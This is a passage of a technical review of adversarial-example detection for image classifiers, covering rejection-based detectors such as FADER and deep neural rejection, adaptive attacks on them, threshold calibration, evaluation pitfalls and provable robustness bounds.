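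### Distance between score patterns

The combiner compares only scores, so for an image far from all training data it receives a list of 30 biases. The system rejects the image only if that list is unlike those from the training data.

Suppose each layer scores a clean image 1 for its own class and −1 for each of the other nine. If all 30 biases are −1, the list of biases differs from any class's clean pattern by 2 in one score per layer, so the squared distance is 3 × 2² = 12. If class A's bias is 0.2 at every layer and the other biases stay at −1, the squared distance from A's pattern falls to 3 × 0.8² = 1.92. With γ = 1, which Crecchi and colleagues report for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 combiners, the kernel value rises from 0.000006 to 0.15. Images unlike anything in the data would then get substantial support for A.

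### Other combiners

In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression on attacks to combine 12 scores: Mahalanobis distance, local intrinsic dimensionality and a one-class SVM score, each computed at four layers. When the training and test attacks were the same, the combination had the best AUROC in 22 of 24 settings.

The combined detector did much worse in some tests on unfamiliar attacks. In one test, using a network trained on CIFAR-100, it was fitted on a single-step attack and tested on a multi-step attack. Its AUROC was 60.3%, compared with 99.5% when it was fitted on the multi-step attack. The Mahalanobis detector alone still reached 98.1%. Local intrinsic dimensionality alone dropped to 31.5%, and the regression had probably given it too much weight.

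A combiner that uses only clean data avoids this problem. Feature squeezing, for instance, takes the highest score. Yun and colleagues combine two scores. One measures how well small networks can reconstruct earlier representations from the last one, and the other measures how stable the output is under slight transformations. They rank each score among those of clean inputs, convert the rank to a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and add the squares. A score at either the 2.5th or the 97.5th percentile adds 1.96², or about 3.8, so the detector can also flag images that look too normal. That could be useful, since Carlini and Wagner found that attacked CIFAR-10 images usually had higher density scores than their originals.

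### One layer or three

Sotgiu and colleagues compared deep neural rejection with neural reject, its single-layer predecessor, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack took the rejection rule into account, and they increased the maximum L2 perturbation in steps. On clean images, the undefended network did slightly better than either detector, because both detectors rejected some clean images. Under attack, both detectors did better than the undefended network, and deep neural rejection, which uses three layers, did slightly better than neural reject.

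As in the iCub experiment, rejection helped most at small perturbation budgets and failed once the altered images resembled members of the wrong class.

For L2 budgets between 0.1 and 1 on CIFAR-10, and at 0.5 on MNIST, the single-layer detector rejected more images than the multi-layer one but was less accurate. In that range, the extra layers improved accuracy by helping the system label attacked images correctly rather than by rejecting more of them. Sotgiu and colleagues infer that deep neural rejection has tighter boundaries around the classes, but a lower rejection rate is weak evidence for this. A simpler explanation is that the earlier layers' scores still favor the true class and the combiner relies on them. In the FADER timings for CIFAR-10, however, the three-layer detector took more than six times as long as the single-layer one.

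### Training the parts together

Crecchi and colleagues complain that the classifiers in multilayer detectors "are not jointly trained to perform rejection". Sotgiu and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation of their own system and left end-to-end training to future work.

In FADER, each RBF network learns its centres, widths and weights together, but the paper describes no step that trains the layer networks and the combiner as one system. It calls the detector "end-to-end differentiable", which means that a gradient can pass from the output back to the image. Joint training by gradient descent would need this property, which also helps attackers, but the property does not show that the detector was trained jointly.

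Every component of the system learns to classify clean images, and the system gains the ability to reject inputs only when the designer sets the threshold θ. Training for rejection requires a loss that accounts for rejections, or examples the system should reject. Joint training could also lose the benefit of stacking, because the combiner would again learn from scores on the images used to train the layer detectors.

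Some methods do learn when to refuse. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, describe one from 2019 by Laidlaw and Feizi that learns a classifier together with the region where it should abstain. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, keep the classifier fixed but train a second network, the verifier, against attacks on the rejection rule. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack alters each image with three aims:

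- The classifier should predict a chosen wrong class.
- The verifier should lose the true class.
- The activations in late layers should resemble those of clean members of the wrong class.

The verifier learns to give these altered images their true labels. In use, the system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too little probability to the class the classifier predicted. The class prototypes, which are median activations, only guide the training attacks.

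With about 5% false rejections, the verifier caught 43% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 49% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. The attackers knew the rejection rule and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, removing the training against attacks reduced the share caught from 46% to 0.2%. The protection did not carry over reliably to an L2 attack, where the verifier caught 62% on STL-10 but only 4% on CIFAR-10. Using prototypes to guide the training attacks improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection somewhat worse.

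### Setting θ on clean data

A threshold of zero can be useless for an SVM, even though it lies midway between the training targets of +1 and −1. Crecchi and colleagues list a penalty setting C of 0.0001 for their CIFAR-10 combiner. C is the maximum weight of any support vector, so with about 1,000 training images per class, a class's own examples can add at most 0.1 to its score. In a standard SVM, no image could then score above about −0.8, and a threshold of zero would reject everything. The setting may be a misprint, since it lies outside the search range given in the paper. However, the combiner kept all 10,000 training examples as support vectors, which is what such a small C should produce.

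Designers derive the threshold θ from clean images that the detector did not train on. To reject 10% of 1,000 such images, they sort the images by highest class score and set θ to the 100th lowest score. Conformal calibration uses the same reasoning about ranks.

The false rejection rate depends on the size and type of the clean sample used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues aimed for a rate of 5% and repeatedly drew new calibration sets. The actual rate had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points with 100 images per set and 0.25 with 2,500. The type of image mattered far more. A threshold set on ordinary photographs rejected 6.5% of blurred images, 35.0% of noisy ones and 78.8% of pixelated ones, although none were adversarial. Recalibrating on the new kind of image brought the rate back to about 5%, but someone has to notice that the inputs have changed.

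Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each predicted class, at the 95th percentile of that class's anomaly scores on clean inputs. This prevents a class with unusually varied members from accounting for most of the false rejections.

The table shows the tradeoff between detection and false rejections at different thresholds for Yun and colleagues' detector, under a static single-step attack on CIFAR-10. As before, a rejection counts as correct only if the image was an attack.

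| False rejection rate | Clean images correct | Attacked images correct | Overall, 1% attacks | Overall, 10% attacks | Overall, 50% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 88.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 84.7% | 85.9% | 90.9% |
| 15% | 80.3% | 98.6% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 89.5% |

A 10% false rejection rate is the best of these four settings only if attacks make up between about 41% and 76% of all inputs. The experiments on deep neural rejection and FADER used this rate, which would reject too many clean inputs in a system that is rarely attacked. On MNIST, an ordinary network misclassifies fewer than 1% of digits, so false rejections would outnumber its errors by more than ten to one.

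Yun and colleagues recommend 1% if at most 1% of inputs are attacks, and 10% if the share is unknown. The 10% figure comes from multiplying the two accuracies to get a lower bound on overall accuracy. But overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so the smaller one is a tighter lower bound, and using it favours 5%.

All these thresholds limit false rejections. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) instead calibrates an approval rule to limit false approvals, which are approved inputs whose predicted class an attack has changed. On average, these make up at most a chosen share of all inputs, attacked or not. A rule that approves nothing also meets this limit, so meeting it is not enough to make a rule useful.

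### When attacks are rare

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and it rejects 55% of the attacks and 10% of the clean inputs. It would reject 55 attacks and 9,990 clean inputs, so only about 0.5% of its 10,045 rejections would be attacks. Someone who reviewed all the rejections would check about 183 inputs for every attack found, and the other 45 attacks would get through.

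Even if the system caught all 100 attacks, they would still make up only 1% of the rejections. Cutting the false rejection rate to 1% would raise that share to 5.2% if the system still caught 55% of attacks, but a looser threshold would normally miss more of them. For half of the rejections to be attacks, the false rejection rate would have to be about 0.055%.

Standard tests do not reveal this problem. Sotgiu and colleagues alter every test image whenever ε is above zero, so their accuracy under attack applies to a system that receives only altered images.

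In practice, the attacker can influence how common attacks are. If each attempt independently had a 55% chance of being detected, and an attacker made five, the system would catch all five only about 5% of the time. Rejection is therefore much more useful if it has consequences, such as blocking the sender.

### How accuracy under attack rewards refusal

Accuracy under attack counts both rejections and correct labels as successes. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues' undefended classifier labelled 47.2% of the images correctly. With the detector set to 5% false rejections, accuracy under attack was 96.1%. According to separate figures, the system rejected 90.5% of the images and correctly labelled only 5.7%. It therefore rejected about 41% of the images even though the classifier would have labelled them correctly.

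A refusal may be acceptable at a locked door, where someone can try again, but Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed limit sign and may need a person to take over. An attacker can disrupt such a system by making it refuse an input, without causing a wrong label.

They show how badly the usual measure can miss this, using CCAT, a defence that rejects images on which the network has low confidence. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, 75.5% of test digits passed the usual test, meaning that the system labelled the clean digit correctly and the attack could not make it accept a wrong label. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 per pixel could make the system reject the image.

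Chen and colleagues therefore assign a loss to each refusal, which is larger for smaller changes to the image. In one version, refusing an image changed by r has a loss of 1 − r/ε. With r = 0.02 and ε = 0.4, the loss is 0.95, compared with 1 for a wrong label. The attacker may choose whichever change produces the largest loss, so CCAT's average loss is at least 0.993 × 0.95, or 0.94. Under the usual measure, its loss would be 0.245.

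The right penalty for refusals depends on the application, so they also recommend plotting a curve. Each point corresponds to a size of change, and refusals count as errors up to that size but are allowed beyond it. The curve runs from letting the system refuse any altered image to requiring it to label all of them correctly.

### What a rejection means

A detector can reject attacks, inputs from unfamiliar classes and difficult clean images, but each calls for a different response. An operator might block the source of an attack, collect examples of a new class, or ask a person to label a difficult image.

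Distinguishing ambiguity from novelty separates some of these causes. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) points out that the classical rule for ambiguous inputs does not depend on how common an input is. The rule rejects a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 even if the training set contains many like it.

Deep neural rejection compares only the highest score with θ, so it discards evidence about why that score is low. Suppose θ is 0. The scrawl might score −0.1 for 4, −0.2 for 9 and −1 for the other digits, while a picture of a shoe might score −1 for every digit. The system rejects both in the same way, although the full list of scores would distinguish them. Even the full list may not identify an attack, because a 4 that someone has altered to make the network classify it as a 9 could have the same scores as the scrawl.

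*UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024) uses a second test to separate attacks from new classes. The system compares an image's features with those of its prototypes, a small set of typical training images (about 0.17% of the total). If the similarity to the nearest prototype is too low, a denoising autoencoder cleans the image and the system measures the similarity again. If it is now high enough, the system treats the original as an attack and classifies the cleaned copy. Otherwise, it treats the image as a new class and stores a new prototype. With a threshold of 0.65, an image whose similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.75 counts as an attack, and one that only reaches 0.52 counts as a new class.

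They trained the system on nine CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the tenth, trucks. With features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, it recognised 83% of the trucks as new. With features from VGG-16, an older network, it recognised 62%. In separate tests with DINOv2 and all ten classes, it correctly labelled 76% to 82% of attacked images, depending on the attack. Without the similarity tests, the autoencoder and classifier did 10 to 14 percentage points better. The full system's accuracy on unattacked images was 92.9%, compared with 97.6% for the undefended network.

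The system treats a rejected image as either an attack or a new class, so neither label is right for a difficult clean image from a known class. The autoencoder is supposed to leave clean images unchanged, so the system will probably still find such an image dissimilar to the prototypes and label it a "new class". The same happens to an attacked image that the autoencoder fails to repair. The system then stores the attacked image as a prototype, which may make similar attacks look familiar later. None of the attacks in the tests targeted the detector, so the results do not show how easily an attacker could add prototypes this way.

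## Tests by attackers who know the rejection rule

A static attack can fail even against a weak detector. In the earlier two-prototype example (A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), γ = 0.5, θ = 0.3), the detector rejects an image that stops just past the midpoint. It also rejects one that overshoots B and lands at (6, 0), where the support for B is 0.14, although a smaller change would have evaded the detector.

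Crecchi and colleagues saw signs of overshooting on MNIST. When the attacker was unaware of the detector, the accuracy of three of their four detectors rose again at the largest perturbations, along with the rejection rate. They attribute this to the images moving away from all the training data again. An attacker with a larger budget can always choose a smaller change, so the rise in accuracy reflects a weakness in the attack. Attackers who took the detector into account had already done much better than those who did not against deep k-nearest neighbours, MagNet and feature squeezing.

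### What the adaptive attacker minimises

The adaptive test in the FADER paper, which Sotgiu and colleagues had introduced for deep neural rejection, uses this objective:

Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′)

Here y is the true class, and the maximum covers every other class except rejection. The scores come from the complete detector, including its combiner. The attacker searches within the budget ε for the altered image x′ with the lowest Ω. Minimizing Ω lowers the true class's score and raises the strongest competitor's, and the search continues even after the competitor's score is higher.

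The competing scores have to exclude rejection because its score is the constant θ. In the example, the scores at (2.1, 0) are 0.110 for A and 0.164 for B. If rejection were included, its 0.3 would be the highest competing score there, so raising B's score slightly would not change Ω. The attacker would gain only by lowering A's score, which could lead further into the rejection region.

Crecchi and colleagues write that Ω is negative when the attack succeeds, but Ω can also be negative when the attack fails. At (2.1, 0), Ω is −0.054, and the detector still rejects the image because B's score is below the threshold θ. The attack succeeds only if a wrong class scores higher than both the true class and θ.

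### Flat regions where the search stalls

An objective of this kind is useful only if the search can follow its slope. At distance d, the slope of a Gaussian kernel exp(−γd²) has size 2γd·exp(−γd²), which shrinks very quickly once γd² is large. With γ = 1, the slope is 0.74 at distance 1, 0.07 at distance 2 and 0.0000009 at distance 4. With γ = 0.01, it is still 0.07 at distance 4.

Deep neural rejection is especially prone to this problem because its combiner uses γ = 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Suppose each layer gives one class a score of 1 and all the others −1. If two layers still give the 1 to an image's true class and the third gives it to a wrong class, the image's scores are at distance 4 from the wrong class's usual pattern. Small changes to the image then barely affect the combiner's support for the wrong class. Crecchi and colleagues found that attacks on this detector often got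 stuck inside rejection regions, where the gradient was close to zero.

A search that multiplies the gradient by a fixed number hardly moves where the gradient is very small. The standard search in the comparison avoids this by using steps of equal length, but it can still get trapped around a shallow local optimum that is wider than its steps. The adjusted search tries a range of step sizes at each step and keeps one that lowers the objective, so it can sometimes jump past such an optimum.

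Longer steps do not help if the slope leads the search in the wrong direction. Suppose an image of A starts at (−1, 0) in the two-prototype example. A's score has a slope of 0.61 there, more than 30,000 times the slope of B's, so the search moves left, away from both A and B. Both scores fall to zero and the detector rejects the image, even though B's accepted region begins 3.45 units to the right. The detector looks strong here only because of a form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes adversarial examples hard for a gradient search to find without removing them.

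### The FADER scores under both searches

Crecchi and colleagues ran both searches against every model at one L2 budget per dataset. The table gives accuracy under attack, with the standard search before the slash and the adjusted one after it.

| Model | MNIST, ε = 1.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2 | ImageNet10, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| Neural reject | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.41 |
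| One-layer FADER | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.51 / 0.40 |
| Deep neural rejection | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.95 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Three-layer FADER | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.55 |

Under the standard search, deep neural rejection scores 1.00 on MNIST and 0.95 on CIFAR-10. Both are close to the scores expected if the attack had no effect. On MNIST, that score would be 1.00 because the detector labels nearly all accepted digits correctly and the scoring rule counts the 10% of inputs the detector rejects as successes for the detector. The adjusted search reduces the scores to 0.71 on MNIST and 0.53 on CIFAR-10.

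The adjusted search is not always the stronger one. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than the standard search against four of the five models, including the undefended network. A fair comparison therefore takes the lower score for each model:

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Neural reject | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| One-layer FADER | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
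| Deep neural rejection | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Three-layer FADER | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Even these figures may be too high, because an attacker can run both searches on each image and use whichever works. Against one-layer FADER on CIFAR-10, the standard search fooled the system on 60% of images and the adjusted search on 54%. Accuracy against an attacker using both would be between zero, if the searches overlapped as little as possible, and about 0.40, if they mostly fooled the system on the same images. For deep neural rejection, the range is narrower, from 0.48 to 0.53, because the standard search succeeded on only 5% of images.

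### Is FADER as robust as the detectors it replaces?

Crecchi and colleagues conclude that FADER is about as effective against adversarial examples as the original detectors. The lower scores support this for one layer, where FADER scores 1 to 3 percentage points below neural reject. With 1,000 test images, a score near 0.40 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

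With three layers, deep neural rejection and FADER perform equally well on ImageNet10, but FADER is 9 points behind on MNIST and 13 points behind on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, deep neural rejection improves on the undefended network by 15 points and three-layer FADER by only 2. Three-layer FADER also does no better on CIFAR-10 than one-layer FADER, although it takes almost four times as long to run.

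Deep neural rejection may be no more robust and only harder to search. Its scores changed the most between the two searches, which suggests that a better search might lower them further. FADER's learned kernels may produce smoother scores that are easier to attack with either search. The published results cannot settle this because they only give upper limits on each model's true accuracy under attack.

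On CIFAR-10, only deep neural rejection clearly beats random rejection under attack. All the detectors reject 10% of clean images. If a system rejected 10% of all images at random and used the undefended network for the rest, its accuracy under attack would be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38, or 0.44, slightly better than neural reject and both versions of FADER. The same baseline would score 0.28 on MNIST and 0.31 on ImageNet10, where every detector does much better.

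The budgets are also small. An L2 change of 0.2, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by 0.0036, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. On ImageNet10 the change is 0.0026. Only the MNIST budget, at 0.054 per pixel, is several steps. The L∞ limit of 8/255 that Vashagh and Razavi-Far use on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 change of up to 1.74, nearly nine times the CIFAR-10 budget in the FADER table.

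The protected networks are small or old. The MNIST network has three convolutional layers and a layer of 32 units, and Crecchi and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 network as lightweight. For ImageNet10 they used AlexNet and kept only its outputs for ten classes. These results may not carry over to larger networks, because their representations could be easier or harder to manipulate.

### Security evaluation curves

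Because a score at one perturbation budget is a poor guide to results at others, Crecchi et al. and Sotgiu et al. plot security evaluation curves, which show accuracy as the budget grows. The curves extend to an L2 budget of 5 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10.

For a system that can reject inputs, the curve of accuracy against attack budget depends on the smallest change to each image that produces an accepted wrong label. Suppose these changes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 for five images. Accuracy under attack is then 80% at a budget of 0.2, 40% at 0.5, 20% at 1.0 and zero at 2.0. Attacks rarely find the smallest change, so the curve they produce usually lies above the true one.

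The curve should reach zero at a large enough budget, because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a clean one from another class that the detector accepts. If it doesn't, the attack may have failed. Sotgiu and colleagues add that the test is meant to find where a defence fails, not to list the attacks it withstands. They would consider a defence sufficiently robust if it fails only when the changes are large enough to alter what the image shows.

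A true accuracy curve also cannot rise after the jump that the scoring rule can cause at zero. Any later rise means that the attack missed a smaller change that would have worked better. Crecchi and colleagues report that accuracy rose at small budgets even under their adaptive attack, and they attribute this to blind-spot examples, as in the iCub experiment. This explanation describes where the search ended up, but if accuracy kept rising after the initial jump, the search was failing in their experiment too.

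Curves also matter for ranking models, because the curves of two models can cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the L2 budget for a set of published CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking. For each image, they also take the smallest successful change found by any attack in a large pool. Using this method would remove the uncertainty about overlap in the FADER table. Their classifiers always give a label, so applying the method to a detector requires counting an attack as successful only when the detector accepts the input and labels it wrongly.

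### Ten detectors in 2017

Adaptive tests of detectors became prominent with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors from seven papers. They considered one attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew its design but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. A strong static attack alone showed that six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed. Against the attacker who knew everything, five detectors made no difference, three made the attack slightly harder, and two made it considerably harder, but only on simple datasets.

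The table gives the average L2 change that this attacker needed for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Dataset | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained on attacks | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Trained detector on an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
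| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first two detectors had caught about 98% of static attacks on MNIST, but they increased the change an attacker needed to make by only about a tenth. Kernel density did best on MNIST, where evading it took a change of 3.81, which people could begin to notice. A smaller change may be enough in practice, because the attack required a density higher than that of half the training images, while a practical threshold would accept most clean images. An attacker who estimated the density from a separate 5% of the training data did equally well. On CIFAR-10, kernel density had already failed against the static attack.

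Feinman and colleagues' dropout measure did better on CIFAR-10, where attackers had to make changes about five times as large, though still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner's initial attack on this detector also mostly failed, with 60% of the images caught. Its objective was hard to optimise because it combined quantities on very different scales. With a better objective, 98% of attacks succeeded. Had they stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared far stronger than it was, as deep neural rejection did under the standard search.

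One of the other detectors looked for unusual variation in directions where clean images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST because those directions mostly correspond to pixels near the border, which are almost always black in clean digits but not in attacked ones. An attacker could leave those pixels unchanged, and clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images showed no such difference.

Carlini and Wagner recommended testing on more datasets than MNIST, showing that informed attackers fail, and reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of clean inputs. The FADER tests partly follow the first two recommendations, but they let the detector reject 10% of clean inputs, which makes attacks much easier to detect.

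### Large changes that leave the label alone

In the July 2026 study *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Ali Borji tested distance-based detectors on drastically altered images that the network still labels correctly. The main test used CIFAR-10 images with an L2 change of about 12. In a pilot, five participants recognised only 9% of images altered this much.

The detection rate of Mahalanobis distance in the penultimate layer fell from 1.00 to 0.00 once the attacker also minimised that distance. With suitable weights on the distance, the network kept its label for at least 99% of images, and the changes to the images stayed almost the same size. Too much weight made the attack fail, so a careless test could have made the combined system look robust.

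Borji then tested four detectors, each with a threshold that rejected about 5% of new clean images. The last two rows show detection rates when the attacker minimised the distances named on the left.

| Attacker's objective | Shared covariance, last layer | Separate covariances, last layer | Mahalanobis, earlier layer | Nearest neighbours by angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label only | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
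| Also evade the shared-covariance detector | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Also evade shared-covariance detectors at both layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the penultimate layer, called the "last layer" here, evading the shared-covariance detector also defeated the detector with a separate covariance for each class, which the attacker had not targeted. Detection at the earlier layer still caught 22% of the images until the attacker targeted that layer too. The nearest-neighbour detector missed even the images from the attacker who ignored detection, because the images' representations pointed in nearly the same direction as those of training images.

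The detector with separate covariances caught none of the adaptive attack's images when its threshold was based on clean images not used to fit the detector. Borji had first set the threshold using the same images that determined the means and covariances, and the detector then caught every attack image. A covariance matrix with many entries fits the peculiarities of its own training images, so new images tend to look more distant. That first threshold rejected 77% of new clean images instead of the intended 5%, and the detector caught the attacks because it rejected most images.

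Detection also depends on the network. On a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches, Mahalanobis distance caught at most 50% of the altered images even when the attacker didn't try to evade it.

This attack is easier in one respect than an ordinary adversarial attack, because the image already has a normal representation of the correct class and the attacker only has to preserve it. In an ordinary attack, the attacker has to make the representation resemble that of a different class. The result therefore shows that very different images can have similar representations, but not that an attacker can evade the detector while causing a wrong label.

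Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested that case in November 2026. They used the detectors' own scores to attack several of them, aiming for a chosen wrong class and changing each pixel by up to 8/255. For attacks that fooled the classifier, the table gives the share that the detector accepted at a false rejection rate of about 5%.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
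| Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Verifier trained against attacks | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The Mahalanobis detector here was a simplified one that ignores correlations between features, so the full version might do somewhat better. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.55%, so it almost always scored attacked images as more typical than clean ones. The verifier did best, but it does not measure distance to prototypes when it checks an input, and its protection did not reliably extend to L2 attacks.

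### Current standards for testing detectors

The usual guidance comes from a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its advice as adapting attacks to the defence, using several kinds of attack and checking that each search has converged. For ordinary classifiers, many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs little tuning. Scionis and colleagues point out that its results do not show how close they are to the worst case, so a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack.

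Detectors are harder to test with a fixed set because the attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, defeated four more published detectors with an attack designed to do both, reducing accuracy to zero. Against one detector, whose designers had reported a 2% attack success rate, the new attack succeeded 100% of the time at the same budget and a false rejection rate of 5%.

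Adaptive testing has since become more common in work on new detectors. *GraphRectify*, from October 2026, includes attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also confirmed that every attacked image in their results fooled the classifier and stayed within the budget. They repeated their main test with two L∞ attacks not used in training, one of which started from AutoAttack's images. The verifier's results hardly changed, so a single weak attack is less likely to explain them, although all three attacks follow gradients and could miss the same adversarial images.

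Errors in software can also make a defence look strong. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scoring each by how close it came to the best result any of them found. On CIFAR-10, one well-known attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of objective.

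A detector's reported robustness can also be checked without a new attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with enough computation, one can turn a detector that is robust up to some distance into a classifier with similar robustness up to half that distance. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known one, the test was probably too weak. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, 12 had such results.

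## What can be proved about rejection by distance

A proof covers every change to an input up to a given size, while a failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. For detectors that accept an input only near a prototype, the simplest proof uses the triangle inequality, which states that the direct path between two points is never longer than a path through a third.

Suppose changing an image by some amount moves its representation by at most L times that amount. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose also that the clean image's representation lies at distance d from a wrong class's prototype, and that the detector accepts an image as that class only if its representation is within r of the prototype. A change of size ε leaves the representation at least d − Lε from the prototype, so the detector cannot accept the image as that class while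 ε is below (d − r)/L.

In the two-prototype example, the clean image of A at (1, 0) is at distance 3 from B's prototype, and the acceptance radius is 1.55. If L is 10, no change smaller than (3 − 1.55)/10 = 0.145 can get the image accepted as B, however much the attacker knows. The image is at distance 1 from A's prototype, so the system still labels it A after any change smaller than (1.55 − 1)/10 = 0.055. For changes between these two sizes, an attacker may be able to make the system reject the image but cannot make it give the wrong label.

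Without rejection, the label flips after a move of 1, which gives a guarantee of 0.1. Shrinking the radius to 1, the smallest value that still accepts this image, raises the guarantee to 0.2. If both classes have the same radius and the detector accepts the clean image, rejection can at most double the guarantee.

The smaller radius also rejects every clean image at a distance of more than 1 from its prototype. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that a similar tradeoff is unavoidable in a two-class problem, where no choice of rejection region improves robustness without reducing performance on clean inputs.

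The maximum slope of the score gives a similar bound for a detector that sums many kernels, even though the region it accepts is not a ball. In the example, B's score is 0.011, the threshold is 0.3 and the score changes by at most 0.61 per unit of distance. The representation must therefore move at least 0.47 to reach the threshold, and the guarantee is about 0.05. This is weaker than 0.145 because the calculation uses the steepest slope everywhere. With hundreds of support vectors, the bounds on the individual slopes add up and the guarantee usually shrinks further.

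### How large L can be

The FADER framework sets no upper limit on L, because it takes the network as given and describes only how the network's representations are processed. In the iCub experiment, adversarial changes of size 10 moved the features by 2.386 on average, so L was at least about 0.24 for the layer that produced them. A guarantee needs an upper limit on L, and measurements like this give only lower limits.

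For ReLU networks, computing L exactly is NP-hard, and even approximating it well is intractable, as *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) explains. Designers can instead get an upper bound on L by multiplying together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. For ten layers with a maximum factor of 2 each, the bound is 1,024, even if no change is doubled by all ten. Using it lowers the guarantee in the example from 0.145 to 0.0014, which is still valid but too small to be useful.

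The network has to keep the classes far apart relative to L, so a small L is not enough by itself. Dividing every feature by 10 reduces L from 10 to 1, but it also reduces d to 0.3 and r to 0.155, so the guarantee is still 0.145. Increasing the separation relative to L may require a much larger network. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj about two-layer networks that fit n random points with random labels. The conjecture is that such a network with m units must have a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(n/m). Reducing that minimum tenfold would take 100 times as many units. The conjecture concerns random labels and the network's output, so it is only a rough guide to the hidden layers of an image classifier.

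### A statistical version of the bound

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) applies the triangle inequality to a nearest-neighbour detector called SPADE. For each class, SPADE measures how far training examples lie from their k-th nearest neighbour in the same class. It then fits a distribution to the largest of these distances using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. SPADE rejects an input if its distance to the predicted class would be extreme for that class.

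Suppose the cutoff for class B is 2, L is 10, and 95% of the relevant distances between examples of A and B are at least 7. Then, by the theorem, with probability 95%, an attacker must change an image of A by at least (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5 to get it accepted as B.

The theorem takes L as given and covers only altered copies of training images. The formula gives the 95% as the probability for a randomly drawn pair, but the text describes the distance between classes as a minimum over pairs. This matters because an attacker can look for the closest pair. If B has 5,000 training examples and 5% of them are closer than 7 to a particular image, the attacker has 250 targets to choose from.

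Atienza and colleagues tested SPADE on single-step attacks with budgets from 0.001 to 0.004. Its average AUROC was 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that caught 95% of the attacks also rejected 54% of clean images. An ordinary nearest-neighbour detector without the extreme value model did almost as well, with an AUROC of 85.8%. The attacks were weak and static, so these results do not test the guarantee.

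### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's theorem needs no Lipschitz constant and applies to any detector. It counts a detector as robust on an image at budget ε if the detector labels the clean image correctly and, for every change up to ε, either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that always answers:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
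2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and copy that input's label.
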